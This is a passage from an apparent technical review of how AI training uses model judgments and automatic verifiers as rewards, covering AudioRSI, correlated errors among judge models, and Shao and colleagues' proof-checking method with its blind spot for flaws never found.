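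Developers can instead keep a reliable outside reward and add the model's judgment to it. *AudioRSI* (2026) does this with questions about sound recordings. The model earns one reward for the right answer and another for reasoning it judges to be better, so its judgment mostly separates attempts that score the same against the answer key. This method limits the damage when the model's judgment is wrong, but it requires an answer key.

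Using a different model as the judge helps less than one might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they counted as about two independent votes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5 percent of prompts. That agreement makes random error less of a concern, but the two judges could still share a preference for the wrong thing.

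Shao and colleagues reply that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In their last two rounds of training, they replaced human labels with many automatic checks of each proof, then checked the reported flaws a second time. If enough reports survived the second check, the proof received a low score. This should work well for flaws that the verifier finds only sometimes, since more attempts give it a better chance of finding them.

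Automatic labelling can't correct for a flaw that the verifier never finds. If no check finds a genuine flaw in a proof, the proof receives a perfect score, so the verifier then trains on any flawed proof it missed as an example of correct work. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments when they compared the two. A developer could keep making this comparison throughout training. If experts examined 100 randomly chosen proofs with perfect scores and found no flaws, the true share of flawed proofs among all those with perfect scores would probably be below about 3 percent.
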